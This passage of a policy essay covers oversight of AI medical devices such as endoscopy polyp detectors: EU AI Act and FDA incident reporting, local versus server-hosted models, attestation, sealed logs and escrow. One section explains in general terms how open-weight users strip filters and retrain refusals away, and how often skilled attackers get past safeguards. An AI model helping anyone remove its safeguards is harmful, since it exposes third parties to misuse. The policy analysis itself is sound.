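If a type of device is on the market before 2 August 2028, its maker can keep selling new units without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. Retraining a weak model could end this exemption, which gives the maker a reason to leave it unchanged. The 2030 deadline limits the exemption for public authorities, and makers who sell to public hospitals should check whether that deadline applies to them.

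From 2028, the device maker will have to design the detector to record events automatically and let a person ignore its output or stop it. A button that hides the marks would meet part of this requirement and would work on a local device without a network. The maker also has to monitor the product after sale. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* adds that a provider must correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and give authorities access to its logs on request.

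The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign competent people to oversee the detector, monitor it according to the instructions, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it endangers patients. The hospital must also keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and a provider has the same qualified duty. The provider will usually control the logs if the detector runs on a server, but the hospital may have to keep them if it runs on a local device, even if the maker chose a format that the hospital can't read. The purchase contract should therefore specify who stores the log and who can open it.

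The Commission can limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's duties on logging and human oversight. It can't limit those under Article 26, so the hospital's duties will remain. Mondaq's *EU New Guidance on the Interplay Between Medical Device Regulations* says manufacturers can combine much of the paperwork with their medical-device files but must still meet the logging requirements in full. That advice predates any exemption the Commission may grant by August 2027.

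The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Omnibus made this change for machinery in July 2026, but not for medical devices.

### Reporting an incident in Europe

A missed lesion falls under existing medical-device law. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, AI Act incident reports for medical devices cover only one category of serious incident, which Taylor Wessing (2025) identifies as infringements of fundamental rights. An example might be a detector that works much worse for one ethnic group.

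The Medical Device Regulation defines an incident as a malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on the AI Act. The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. Trend reporting suits AI better than single-case reporting, but the manufacturer can only find a trend in incidents it learns about.

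The draft guidance interprets the AI Act broadly in other respects. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that an indirect link between the system and the harm would be enough, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. A detector that leads a doctor to overlook a lesion has such an indirect link to the harm, even though the doctor made the diagnosis.

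Taylor Wessing says the draft would give a hospital 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident, and would bar anyone from altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation before the authorities know about it. On a local device, an automatic update could destroy the evidence. A unit with two storage slots keeps the old version after one update but overwrites it at the next. The hospital should disconnect the unit and keep it, or the maker should provide a way to block updates and copy both slots. On a server, the operator can archive the faulty version and replace it for everyone the same day.

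### What American incident reports miss

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if they must act to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

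*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. None gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional. For medical devices in general, the figures were 22% and 43%. An investigator could not use such records to find out whether a detector fails more often with one make of endoscope.

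Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports in the database, or 63%. The four largest product categories in Babic and colleagues' table add up to 82%, which doesn't support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. They warn that a high number of reports may only mean that a manufacturer is diligent. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of reports without knowing how often doctors use the device.

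The FDA has a separate category for software that detects lesions in the gut, and it isn't among the 20 categories with reports. The dataset contains only devices cleared by the FDA's most common route, so it may leave out some detectors. Even so, it is hard to believe that no reports means no missed lesions. If 10,000 units each examined 1,000 patients a year, 40% of the patients had one adenoma, and the detectors missed 5% of these, there would be 200,000 misses a year. A system of individual reports could never handle that many, and most of the misses would be within the detector's stated performance anyway.

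Babic and colleagues make the same point with a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, because it allowed a 20% chance of that. If it estimates 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single patient's report would show it. They propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in how hospitals use their devices, along with performance checks. For a local device, this would require combined counts of confirmed cases, which few manufacturers now collect.

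One case in the database resembles the missed lesion. HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow to the heart from scans, gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the first result was wrong. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. It already had the evidence because hospitals send it their scans for analysis. The maker of a local detector would have had to ask the hospital for the recording.

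Other evidence on American devices is suggestive but hard to interpret:

- *Adverse events:* *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice.
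- *Recalls:* Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI devices and found more recalls among those without published information on clinical studies. Devices that people had used incorrectly had about 3.3 times the rate of recall, but the uncertainty range, from 0.97 to 10.7, includes no difference at all.
- *A surgical device:* Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes TruDi, which guides instruments during sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about it in roughly three years before the company added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The second period was longer and surgeons may have used the device more, so the increase doesn't show that the AI caused the harm.

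### Models that nobody can switch off

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause tool-using inference for its most capable models. It could do so because those models ran on computers it controlled. Google can't do the same with Gemma 3, a family of language models whose weights it publishes. It can stop offering the files, but a copy already on someone's Coralboard will keep working, even with no network connection.

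The maker of a locked endoscopy unit keeps partial control over its model, because it can require the unit to check in regularly and stop the model by withholding approval. The maker permanently loses this control if it publishes the weights, and also loses it if someone steals them.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards against misuse. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers are combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. A server operator can check questions and answers with separate filters, keep logs and close accounts. Someone who runs the model at home can delete the filters, and can often remove the refusals trained into the weights by training the model further. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a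 more lasting safeguard, because the model never learns it, but a user may be able to supply the missing text in a question.

The update also reports that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 6.7%, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why it matters that a server operator can notice repeated failures and block the user, while nobody monitors attempts on a private computer.

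The law has started to reflect this difference. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Its explanation of the safeguards calls for more monitoring from a provider that keeps effective control through a website than from one that has released its model as open source.

### What a chip with one trillion operations a second can run

According to the update, the best models with published weights are less than a year behind the best closed ones. That is a reason for concern about anyone who owns a rack of graphics cards, but it matters little for a Coralboard, which has 2 GB of memory and an accelerator that reaches 1 trillion operations a second. The table shows how much memory a model's weights take up at 4 bits each, a common compact format. Kimi K2 is a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025.

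| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | On a board with 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, smallest version | 270 million | 0.14 GB | Fits easily |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.5 GB | Fits |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 2 GB | Leaves no room for the operating system |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Needs almost seven times the memory |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Needs 250 times the memory |

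A language model generates one token, or piece of a word, at a time. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so the 1-billion-weight model could in theory generate 500 tokens a second. But the chip must also read almost all the weights for each token. If we assume the memory delivers 10 GB a second, the limit is 20 tokens a second, which is still about three times as fast as most people read.

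A large memory card could hold all 500 GB of Kimi K2, and the model uses only about 32 billion of its weights, or 16 GB, for each token. But reading 16 GB from a card at 100 MB a second would take 160 seconds, so a 300-token answer would take more than 13 hours. Training a large model would take far longer. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take this chip over 300,000 years.

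The board can run a polyp detector, recognise speech, or use a small language model to follow simple commands and summarise a short text. The language model can give a false answer about a medicine or help write a fraudulent message, but it can't carry out the long, complicated tasks behind most worries about frontier systems. A program on the board can send questions to a much larger model on a server, but the server's operator can refuse them.

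### Who benefits from control

A local model keeps images in the hospital, works without a network and makes the hospital somewhat less dependent on its supplier. If the model runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can raise the price, leave the country's market or replace a model that the hospital has just tested. Researchers can examine published weights without asking permission. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* credits open models with helping research and widening access, but warns that nobody can contain them after release.

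A central operator can correct the model for everyone at once and refuse dangerous requests. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse of models with published weights is harder to prevent and trace.

Central control matters more when a model can do more harm. A polyp detector can harm patients only where someone uses it, and the doctor can switch off its marks. Its maker needs to find and correct faults but has little reason to watch every examination. The power to refuse or stop a model's use matters much more for a general model that can plan and carry out a serious cyberattack, because the victims may have no connection with the user and no chance to object.

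### Registration, attestation, sealed logs and escrow

Several measures could restore some oversight while the model stays in the hospital.

With a register of individual units, a regulator could find where a withdrawn model is still running. Existing European databases list products and their makers, but not which clinic has which unit. The register would need each unit's serial number, owner and model version, and the date someone last confirmed these details. Hospitals would have to report when they sell or scrap a unit. Reporting would take little work, but the register would be wrong whenever a hospital forgot to do it.

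Attestation lets an auditor verify which software a device has loaded. The auditor sends the device a new random number each time, so an old reply can't be reused. A protected part of the processor signs this number together with hashes of the programs and the model. An offline device can show the signed result as a code on its screen. The manufacturer has to install a secret key in each device at the factory and publish a list of approved hashes.

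The hashes identify the files but don't show whether the model's answers are correct. On a Coral board, the main processor can attest to the model file it sent to the Edge TPU, but this would not reveal a weight that has changed inside the chip. The auditor should therefore also run the model on some stored images with known answers. Attestation doesn't help with a private Coralboard, because the owner can replace the software. Making it compulsory on all computers would let chip makers or governments decide what people may run, which is a lot of power to give them for the sake of controlling a model with a billion weights.

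Sealing a log protects patients' privacy from suppliers and guards the evidence against later changes, which the hash chain described earlier reveals. The hospital can encrypt the log with a key made from two random numbers, one held by the hospital and one by an independent auditor, so that neither can open it alone. If either number is lost, no one can read the log, so a third party should hold spare copies. There should also be a rule on who may demand that the log be opened, because without one a patient's lawyer could wait years for access.

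With escrow, the device maker deposits the model with an independent party, so that auditors can test it even if the maker refuses or goes bankrupt. The deposit should contain the original weights, every compiled file that was sold, the calibration images and the build computer's virtual machine. The escrow holder has to guard it well because it would be an attractive target for thieves. A contract must set out when auditors get access, and they can run tests without getting a copy of the weights. They would also need working hardware to repeat in 2035 an answer from a 2027 examination, so the maker should deposit a few complete devices.
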